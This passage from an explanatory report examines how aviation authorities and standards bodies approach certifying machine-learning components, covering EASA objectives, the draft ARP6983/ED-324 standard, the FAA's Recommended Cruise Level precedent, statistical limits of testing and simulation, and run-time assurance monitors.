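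#### Data and training

Developers use a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and a test set to measure the version they chose. The test result is misleading if the test set contains near copies of training images. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so developers should assign whole flights to each set instead of splitting frames at random.

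They also have to check that the data cover the operational design domain. Suppose the company sorts its images by four kinds of light, three backgrounds, three types of aircraft and five distances. That makes 180 combinations. A set of 90,000 images averages 500 per combination, but it may contain no gliders in low sun over snow.

During training, developers record which data, settings and software produced each version of the model, so that auditors can trace a fault to its source. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers an approval to rely as little as possible on the training computer and its software. An applicant who argues that the training process itself reliably produces a safe model must also qualify the training tools by showing that they are dependable enough for the purpose.

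#### Two rounds of verification

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from the aircraft's requirements to individual parts, build the parts, and then test upwards to the whole aircraft. Machine learning adds another V, which makes a W. In the draft standard, the added V comes first and goes from the requirements for the model, through data and training, to verification of the trained model. The second V covers implementing the model in software and hardware and testing the installed version.

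To verify the trained model, engineers measure its performance on the test set and check that small disturbances, such as camera noise, don't change its output. They also estimate how well the results will hold for inputs that aren't in the data.

The installed model needs its own check because engineers often simplify a network to fit a small processor. Suppose the system warns the pilot when a score is 0.500 or above, and the trained model gives a distant aircraft 0.503. The installed version stores its weights with fewer digits and gives 0.498, so the pilot gets no warning. Engineers can look for such cases by running the same images through both versions and comparing the warnings as well as the scores. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that testing individual software and hardware items can't establish that the two versions match, so the check has to come after integration. If the company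 later changes the processor, it has to work out which evidence to produce again.

#### Monitoring in service

An approved model is frozen, but the conditions it operates in can change. If delivery drones became common three years after the approval, the traffic detector would encounter objects absent from its training data. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, places this problem under the programme that already monitors the safety of aircraft in service. The company may use data from flights to train a better version, but each new version needs its own assurance before installation.

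EASA expects the system to record data for monitoring, continued safety assessment, and accident investigation. A traffic detector gives no warning when it misses an aircraft. To find these misses, the company needs another source of data, such as radio position reports, in addition to the record of warnings.

### What EASA asks for

Learning assurance covers the process from data to trained model. EASA defines it as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The model must also meet its requirements and perform well enough on new and slightly disturbed inputs.

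EASA set out its objectives in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of these objectives. Those with the prefix DM concern data management, and those with the prefix LM concern learning.

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define quality requirements for the data and verify that the data meet them |
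| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and validate the model against them on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the safety argument relies on it |
| LM-04 | Provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse the model may do on new inputs |
| LM-06 | Document every change between the trained and installed model, and show that none degrades its behaviour |

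These objectives replace part of what traceability and structural coverage used to provide, because an auditor can check the data against the requirements. LM-04 is the hardest to satisfy for a large network because it requires a conclusion about untested inputs.

EASA also asks for explainability, in different forms for engineers and pilots. An engineer might use a heat map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. If the map marks the horizon instead of the other aircraft, the network may have learned the wrong feature. A pilot needs something simpler and quicker to read, such as a symbol showing the direction of the other aircraft. Where engineers cannot fully explain a model, EASA expects further safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

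#### From guidance to rules

EASA presents the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. It gives the paper force in individual projects by writing a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a new kind of design, or by recording the matter in a certification review item. According to EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0*, certification projects already use the first two concept papers through special conditions.

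EASA is drafting general rules for AI in aviation. The European Union's AI Act lists requirements for high-risk AI, and its Article 108 connects them to aviation law. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA also wants to allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

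The November proposal is general and doesn't change the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would connect it to those rules. EASA had planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, but had not done so when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the work in September. Comments on the November proposal closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses. Until the rules are final, an applicant has to negotiate special conditions with EASA for its own project.

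EASA's technical guidance is ahead of its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 applications, so it covers agents of the kind that flew the X-62A. But it doesn't make such agents certifiable, because it is a consultation document, which EASA described in its announcement as a "vector of exploration".

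### A draft standard that stops at level C

EASA's objectives state what an applicant has to achieve, and a standard accepted by both industry and authorities would describe how to achieve it, as DO-178C does for conventional software. The joint committee that wrote the Statement of Concerns is preparing ARP6983/ED-324 to be that standard. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but not information security or human factors.

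The first issue of the standard covers only frozen, supervised models. The company still has to do the hazard assessment, and it can't use the standard if the resulting DAL is higher than C. Within these limits, the company has to meet more objectives and produce more evidence for a function whose failure would have more serious effects.

SAE International & EUROCAE say that the installed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also say that safety in machine learning is a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are consistent if the requirement itself includes an error rate. If the requirement allows the traffic detector to miss up to 2% of aircraft, a version that misses 1.8% is correct and one that misses 3% is incorrect. A model can therefore meet its requirement and still be unsafe if the engineers who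 wrote the requirement accepted too many errors.

The committee is behind schedule. A ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a public consultation that August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and publication was then due in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed the standard as under development. In October 2026 the committee's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A report on how reinforcement learning differs from what the standard covers is due in June 2027, so a standard for reinforcement-learning agents is further off.

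The delay matters most in Europe. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is concerned that the standard may not be ready in time to support the rules that the AI Act requires. Applicants could then have binding requirements without an agreed way to meet them.

### The FAA concentrates on the finished model

The FAA thinks the draft standard pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the model that goes into the aircraft. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and then provide evidence that the installed system meets them. The examples below are invented and concern a network that recommends a cruising altitude.

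| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the development data | Differs by 80 feet on average |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and outside it | Gives sensible altitudes at permitted weights; engineers know what it does above them |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Averages 120 feet on new flights |
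| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | 95% confidence that 99% of errors are below 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | At most 40 feet per degree of temperature |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Data include heavy aircraft in very cold air |

The FAA's emphasis has an advantage, since a company can keep perfect records of its data and training and still produce a poor model, and only evidence about the model itself will show this.

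But tests of the finished model can miss faults that a check on the process would find. Suppose the people who labelled images for the traffic detector never marked gliders. Gliders are then unlabelled in both the training set and the test set, so a network that ignores them gets an excellent score. An auditor who checks the labels against the images would find the omission. The FAA's requirement for complete data addresses some of these faults, so the two authorities differ more in emphasis than in the evidence they want. A company that sells in both markets may still have to prepare two sets of documents.

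#### Case by case

EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA is learning from individual applications. The FAA's existing rules for aircraft systems require that equipment perform its intended function and that failures have acceptable effects. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for frozen models. But applicants still lack an accepted way to show compliance, so the FAA works one out with each of them and records it in an issue paper. Once it has seen enough similar projects, it can write a general policy for later applicants to use.

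The roadmap separates the problem into two parts. Engineers first treat the trained model as a mathematical function and check whether it is the right function. They then implement it in software and hardware by conventional methods. For the first part, the FAA is studying the Overarching Properties, a framework that it developed with NASA and industry. An applicant argues that a system has three properties:

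- Intent: the written description of what the system should do is right and complete.
- Correctness: the system does what the description says, in the conditions it will meet.
- Innocuity: anything the system does beyond the description causes no unacceptable harm.

This is close to an assurance case. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A network's unwanted behaviour isn't in a separate piece of code that an inspector could find, so engineers have to look for its effects.

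The roadmap scheduled position papers for early 2026 on particular uses of machine learning, but it set no date for advisory circulars, which would describe methods any applicant could use. In 2024, it estimated that internationally agreed methods for highly critical frozen models might be possible in three to five years.

### A neural network that recommends a cruising altitude

The clearest public example of the FAA's method is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that suggests the best altitude for a flight. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network.

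The company and the FAA deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. It only advises the pilot, who can ignore it, and it is classified as DAL D. This let them work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing a flight to much risk.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list what Collins submitted in its initial white paper:

- the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain
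- the data, how the company collected and selected them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings
- test results that show the network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this new evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements, and recorded this means of compliance in an approved issue paper under project number SP06883WI-Q. The means of compliance applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger software system did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

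An approved issue paper settles how the applicant will show compliance. The equipment still needs approval based on the resulting evidence. Bezzecchi and two colleagues present the project as proof that existing processes can certify new machine-learning methods. One of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins. The project does show that the FAA can agree on a compliance method for a neural network at the lowest level at which software still has to meet safety objectives.

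The function was also unusually suitable for such an agreement. A conventional algorithm can calculate the right answer, so engineers can generate as many correct examples as they like and compare the network with the algorithm anywhere in the function's domain. With five inputs, such as weight and temperature, and 20 values of each, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. At a tenth of a second per combination, one computer could calculate all the correct answers in less than four days.

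They could even limit the error between the tested points. Take a case in which only the temperature differs from the nearest tested point, by at most 2.5 degrees. If the network was wrong by 150 feet at that point, and if the answers of both the network and the algorithm change by at most 40 feet per degree, the error can't exceed:

150 + 2.5 × (40 + 40) = 350 feet

This example shows what a known formula makes possible, though it doesn't describe Collins's own tests. Nobody has a formula that correctly identifies every aircraft in a camera image, so engineers testing a traffic detector depend on images that people have labelled, and they can't work through every possible view of the sky in small steps. The FAA's roadmap also treats networks that replace a calculation separately from those that recognise images or interpret the surroundings. The agreement on cruise levels is therefore a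 useful precedent for other networks that imitate a known calculation, but a much weaker one for machine vision.

### Why level D is easier

The low DAL also helped. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) compares existing standards with how developers build machine-learning systems. It concludes that a low-criticality learned system can meet all applicable objectives if its development follows certain assumptions.

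This is plausible because DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A but only 26 at level D, and most of those that are difficult for a neural network don't apply at level D. The developer doesn't have to review the source code against detailed requirements or measure structural coverage. The main technical task is to test the finished program against its high-level requirements, which is possible even if nobody can interpret the network's weights.

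An applicant at level D therefore doesn't have to resolve the break between requirements and weights, though it still exists. Writing complete requirements also remains difficult, since a test can't reveal a missing requirement.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a later study by Dmitriev, Schumann, Holzapfel and two colleagues, extended the approach to level C. Its system reads airport signs with two different neural networks, so that each can have a lower DAL than the system as a whole. The difficult part is showing that the networks fail independently, because two networks with different designs may still misread the same snow-covered sign if neither was trained on such signs.

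### The first approvals in Europe

PilotEye, a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean, seemed the product most likely to become the first approved use of machine vision. It finds aircraft and other hazards in camera images and alerts the pilot. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes it as supplementing existing traffic-avoidance equipment by looking for things like birds, gliders and parachutes. Daedalean applied to the FAA and EASA at the same time and aimed for level C.

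The expected certification date moved repeatedly. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected certification by early 2025. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that by June the company had passed two of the four audits in which authorities examine a software project, and expected to finish by the end of the year. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave the same date for EASA's first formal approvals in general.

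Runway overrun warning was another candidate. Such a system calculates whether an aircraft can stop on the remaining runway and alerts the crew if it can't. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois suggested that these systems might be the first AI applications, followed by traffic detection, within 12 months. In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation reported in *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* that a runway overrun system for Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners had gained European certification.

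No one has confirmed that Embraer's runway overrun system contains a learned component, and manufacturers have built such systems with conventional software for years, so this may not be the approval that Dubois predicted. EASA's paper of September 2026 lists the agency's recent work on AI, including concept papers, the rule proposal and research, but does not mention an approved product. That omission would be strange if the agency had just granted its first approval, though the list covers guidance and research more than certification projects.

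The FAA's roadmap cites a different kind of precedent, the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance, ACAS X. These standards use risk models developed through machine learning in place of rules that engineers had designed around particular scenarios. A computer uses a model of how aircraft move to work out in advance which advice has the lowest expected penalty, and the equipment looks up the result in tables. Whether this counts as an approved learned function depends on the definition. Like the cruise-level network, ACAS X derives from a mathematical model that engineers can examine, and it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image.

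### What the level C ceiling excludes

The ceiling keeps machine learning out of many of the functions where it would be most useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues want helicopters that detect unforeseen obstacles and automatically calculate a safe path around them. A system that flies this path could cause a crash if the path were wrong, so its DAL may well be A or B. At level C, the company may have to settle for a warning, which prevents an accident only if the crew react in time.

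The ceiling can also lead to deaths. Conventional software can't do some of these jobs well, so the alternative to an imperfect learned function may be no function at all. If a helicopter hits a power line that an uncertified system would have detected, the accident isn't recorded as a failure of machine learning.

EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience with machine learning and no accepted method of assuring it at the highest levels. The committee writing the draft standard includes the authorities and has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. SAE International & EUROCAE describe the ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on research done from 2021 to 2024, describes great potential in autonomous flight control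 and collision avoidance but reports that it is still uncertain how to certify them with confidence.

This reasoning supports caution, but experience at levels C and D may not provide the missing evidence. When a pilot ignores bad advice, nothing happens, and the operator may have no record that the advice was bad. A thousand uneventful flights with an advisory system would then be better evidence of the pilots' judgment than of the network's reliability. To learn how the network would perform with more authority, operators need to record its mistakes even when the crew corrects them.

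The ceiling applies to the learned item, not to the whole aircraft function, so it is less restrictive than it first appears. Under the usual rule for independent parts, a learned component could stay at level C if a conventional level A part provides the main protection. EASA will not lower the level merely because the network belongs to a larger system, so the applicant has to prove that the conventional part can prevent the accident. The usual proposal is a run-time monitor with a trusted backup.

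A learned flight controller could be acceptable on a small drone long before anyone could approve the same controller for an airliner. The FAA's roadmap says that level D may be appropriate on small drones even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control, because a small drone endangers fewer people. Using the controller on drones would also provide experience with direct control of an aircraft, which a cruise-altitude adviser can't provide.

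## How much can test data and flight hours prove?

Flying a learned controller on small drones would produce experience, but a record of safe flights supports only a limited claim about the safety of the next one. The same short calculation gives the limit for a military programme's flights and for a civil applicant's test images.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability *p* on every flight, and the result of one flight doesn't affect another. The probability of *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers can reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the 95% upper limit:

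(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

After 300 flights without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% per flight. One failure in those flights would raise it to about 1.6%.

The same rule applies to flight hours if the failure rate is constant. The table gives the failure-free hours needed to support several targets, and how long a fleet of 100 aircraft would take to fly them if each flew 1,000 hours a year.

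| Target per flight hour | Where it applies | Failure-free hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor failure, small civil aeroplane | 3,000 | 11 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major failure, large civil aeroplane; lower edge of High risk in the US Air Force matrix | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | Lower edge of Serious risk in the same matrix | 3 million | 30 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic failure, large civil aeroplane | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

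For the X-62A's 21 test flights without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13% per flight. If the true rate were 3% per flight, the chance of seeing no failures in 21 flights would still be about half.

Even the 13% limit holds only if the same software flew every time, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of it during the test program. If each flight had tested a different version, every version would have one clean flight and a limit of 95%. That limit is too pessimistic because the versions had much in common, but the number of flights doesn't measure how much, so somebody has to argue it from the design.

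The flights also have to be comparable. If only six of the 21 had included head-on passes, the limit on the failure rate for flights with such passes would be 39%. Each flight also tested the agent together with the safety trips and the pilots, so a record without failures limits their combined failure rate, not the agent's own.

### Why more testing does not reach 10⁻⁹

The argument that testing can't establish such low failure rates is older than the current interest in neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

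Testing can take too long even when developers fix the faults they find and the failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

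Testing has diminishing returns because it tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs another long run without failures before anyone can be confident in it. Retraining a network can also introduce new faults, as Fremont and colleagues found with the taxiing network.

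#### What an observer already believes

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident an observer should be after a clean test. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

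An observer who has good reasons to trust the program before the test can be more confident. In a simple version of their model, prior knowledge counts as *b* extra hours of failure-free running, so *t*₀ becomes *b* + *t*₀. To conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the program has an even chance of running another million hours without failure, the observer must start with *b* = 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the observer believed before the test.

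A developer's past success supports such belief, but less than it seems to. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of *n* projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 11/12, so there is still about an 8% chance that the next system will not be reliable enough. Developers of machine-learned aircraft functions have hardly any completed projects to use as evidence.

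The target is reasonable despite the difficulty of proving that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Other industries have the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

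### From test images to new images

A developer can run a network on 10,000 labelled images much faster than a pilot can fly 10,000 approaches. The developer then knows the error rate on those images but wants to know the rate on new ones. A generalisation bound limits the difference between the two. For a frozen network and *n* independent test images that played no part in its development, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives:

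P(|true error rate − test error rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

With 10,000 images and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007, so there is less than one chance in 1,000 that the true error rate differs from the test result by more than two percentage points.

That is useful for an error rate of 10% but almost useless for a very small one. To limit the difference to 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 18 billion images. Under the zero-failure rule, the developer needs only 300,000 images to show an error rate below 10⁻⁵, if the network gets all of them right. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold for every error rate, including rates near 50%, where test results vary most.

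A bound based on the training images is even looser. Training adjusted the weights to fit those images, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. The taxiing network has more than two million adjustable parameters. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are at least 2^(64,000,000) possible networks. With 100,000 training images, the simplest such bound lets the true error rate exceed the training error rate by about 1,500 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information. Tighter bounds exist for some networks, but a separate test set usually gives more information.

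This matters for civil approval because EASA asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds in its objective LM-04. EASA's guidance is based partly on a joint project with Daedalean, which developed the PilotEye traffic detector. The project's first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, published by EASA, examines the challenges of using neural networks on aircraft. The project also produced the W-shaped development process. EASA later commissioned the MLEAP research project, which studied how to assess data, generalisation and robustness.

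Such formulas don't help if the test images differ from what the aircraft will encounter, and covering many conditions takes a great deal of data. In *Towards certification*, Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) validated a network that predicts how close parts of a fuselage are to structural failure. They point out that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and their network has 26. Testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each input would take 2²⁶ tests, or about 67 million.

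### From errors per image to failures per flight hour

Safety targets are usually set per flight hour, while test results for a vision system are usually reported per image. A system that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. If a single wrong answer could cause a catastrophe, meeting a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would require an error rate of at most one image in 36 trillion.

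Designers avoid such a requirement by combining several images before the system acts. Pai (2025) analyses an aircraft emergency braking system in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs at airports while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew as they approach a restricted area. It could also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning.

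The crew are supposed to see the signs themselves, so losing the warning is a minor failure, which is allowed to occur once in 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment allots a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. An average flight passes two signs, so the allowed probability of missing each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The system examines 12 images during an approach to a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses it in each image with probability 0.1, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

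P(7 or more misses in 12) = Σ C(12, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(12−*k*), for *k* = 7 to 12, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵

Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. With two signs in a four-hour flight, the result is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour, a quarter of the permitted value. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, and calculates that the system would reach the permitted value at a miss rate of about 0.124.

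#### Why correlated errors matter

A network that misses the sign in one image in ten therefore appears to be good enough for a system that misses only one sign in 20,000. This improvement depends on the misses being independent, but 12 images of the same sign, taken within seconds of each other, are very similar. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

The networks below all miss 10% of images, so they would get the same score in a test that only counts missed images. The figures for low sun are invented.

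| How the misses occur | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 10% of the images of every sign | 0.00005 | A quarter of it |
| 70% of images at 1% of signs, in low sun, and 9.4% elsewhere | About 0.009 | About 44 times it |
| Every image of one sign in ten, and none of the others | 0.1 | 500 times it |

Pai acknowledges that real images are not independent, and assumes independence only to set requirements. Developers have to verify the system with realistic sequences of images. Pai also argues that the requirements are sufficient because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. But the requirement per image is not sufficient, since the last two networks in the table meet it and still miss far too many signs. Developers have to test the requirement for the whole sign directly, because that is the one that protects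 the aircraft.

Under the zero-failure rule, supporting a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign requires the system to confirm the sign on about 15,000 separate approaches without a miss. For the per-image requirement, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality and calculates that 26,393 independent images are needed. Filming 2,200 approaches at 12 images each would not be enough, because images from the same approach aren't independent. Pai calls the 26,393 figure pessimistic and suggests that another approximation could lower it. If the error rate is close to 10%, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 images.

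These numbers are manageable for a minor failure, but at 10⁻⁹ per sign, the developer would need three billion approaches. Pai's requirements are also too lenient, because they don't yet cover false detections.

### When simulated hours count

Most flight hours are uneventful, and a simulator can skip them. Take a system that prevents collisions on an aircraft that would meet another on a collision course once in 10,000 hours. Each simulated encounter then represents 10,000 flight hours. If the system succeeds in 300,000 independent encounters without a failure, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per encounter, and the rate is:

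10⁻⁴ encounters per hour × 10⁻⁵ failures per encounter = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Simulating the encounters at one minute each takes 5,000 hours of computing instead of three billion hours of flying. Butler and Finelli found the same exception for conventional software. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check one every tenth of a second, demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission takes about 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. The collision avoidance system could also cause an accident between encounters by reacting to an aircraft that isn't there, so those hours need some testing too.

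Before simulated encounters can replace flight hours, the applicant has to show several things:

- The simulator produces situations as often as they occur in service, or the engineers correct for the difference.
- The network makes the same errors on simulated images as on real images of the same scene.
- The tests use the installed version of the network, on the aircraft's processor or one that gives the same results.
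- The runs are different enough to count as separate trials, and the tester can tell when the system has failed.

In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, Neogi (2024) considers simulation useful but insufficient on its own. The model may be inaccurate, and its assumptions about the surroundings, the operator's response or the computer may be wrong. The computer itself can be difficult to approve. An appendix to EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) analyses the challenges of showing that graphics processors comply with civil guidance for airborne hardware.

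#### The simulator's own failure rate

A method that Littlewood and Strigini describe for uncertain assumptions can be applied to the simulator. The cautious approach is to count every case in which the assumption is false as a failure:

failure rate ≤ failure rate where the simulator is valid + rate of conditions it gets wrong

Suppose the simulation supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but engineers can show only that the simulator is realistic in all but one flight hour in 10,000. The total failure rate they can claim is then about 10⁻⁴ per hour, and more simulation won't reduce it. Even to support the one in 10,000 figure, they need 30,000 representative real flight hours without any event that the simulator gets wrong.

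Engineers can justify a lower total if they have evidence that most of those unfamiliar hours would be harmless. If the system fails in at most one in 100 of them, the total falls to 10⁻⁶. They need knowledge from outside the simulator to show this, such as a physical limit on what the system can do to the aircraft.

Real flights are therefore useful for checking the simulator even when there are too few to measure a failure rate. The FAA and Daedalean made some in a joint project on a landing guidance system for small aeroplanes that uses a neural network to find the runway. According to Daedalean, the project led to an FAA report in 2022, and one aim of the project was to evaluate whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA's intent. Even 100 approaches without a dangerous error would leave an upper limit of about 3% on the chance of such an error per approach.

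FAA research published since then has not overcome these limits. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, evaluated current verification methods and concluded that the field needs better ways to manage uncertainty in learned models. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. A month later, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* applied the Overarching Properties to a study example, an unapproved learned system that lines an aircraft up with the runway.

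### What testing can support on each side

For a civil applicant, direct testing is realistic where the effects of failure are minor. Demonstrating a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour takes 3,000 hours without a failure, which a determined company can fly. The FAA's agreement on the cruise-altitude network, at level D, falls in this category. At 10⁻⁵, the target for a major failure, a large fleet could collect the hours in a few years, but the applicant needs the evidence before the fleet exists, so recorded data and validated simulation have to supply the rest.

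Where testing can't show that software is reliable enough, civil certification has always relied on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the software guidelines of their time for this, arguing that authorities wanted a very low probability of failure, couldn't verify it, and accepted good practice as a substitute. The strong record of conventional avionics software has since given authorities some reason to trust the practice, but that record is weak evidence about learned components.

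A military programme can fly with much less evidence than a civil one, but its flight hours can't prove much more. A fleet of 150 uncrewed fighters, each flying 200 hours a year, would log 30,000 hours a year. It would need ten years without a catastrophic failure to support a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 100 years to support one below 10⁻⁶. After the first 1,000 hours without such a failure, the upper limit on the rate would be 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, far inside the High risk category for a catastrophic mishap. A programme that rates the risk as Medium at that point is relying on analysis and judgement, and it should tell that to the official who accepts the risk.

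Littlewood and Strigini say military requirements are often lower partly because advanced technology protects a crew from the enemy, even though a simpler design would be less likely to fail by itself. That protection can justify accepting a higher risk of failure, but it doesn't make an estimate of that risk any more certain.

Architecture offers both sides a way to reach stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never let a designer assume a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Designers who need more have to add separate protection. On an aircraft, a learned component that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours could have a backup that fails in one of every 10,000 cases in which it has to act. The combined rate is:

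10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Testing the two parts separately takes about 300,000 failure-free hours for the component and 30,000 successful demands on the backup, instead of three billion hours for the whole system.

The multiplication is again valid only if failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can easily miss these shared failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A one-year test would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times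 too low. The evidence for independence has to come from the design. For example, the backup might use a different sensor and be simple enough to verify by reading and proof.

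## Can a conventional monitor replace proof about the learned component?

A backup that engineers can verify by reading and proof protects an aircraft only if it takes over in time. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor triggers the switch to the backup, as the X-62A's safety trips do. If the monitor and backup are good enough, engineers can argue that the aircraft stays safe whatever the network does, without predicting its output for every input.

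This argument is convincing for hazards that ordinary sensors can measure, such as hitting the ground, but much weaker when only the network can detect the hazard.

### How the backup takes over in time

The standards organisation ASTM describes the architecture in F3269-21, an industry standard for drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) divides it into these parts:

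- The complex function is the part that nobody has assured to aviation standards, such as a neural network. It normally controls the aircraft.
- The input manager checks sensor data for consistency and supplies trusted data to the other parts.
- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft or the network with limits that engineers set during design.
- The switch passes on either the network's commands or the backup's.
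- The recovery function is the backup, which might climb, return to level flight or land.

Engineers have to assure every part except the complex function. A person can also act as the complex function or the backup.

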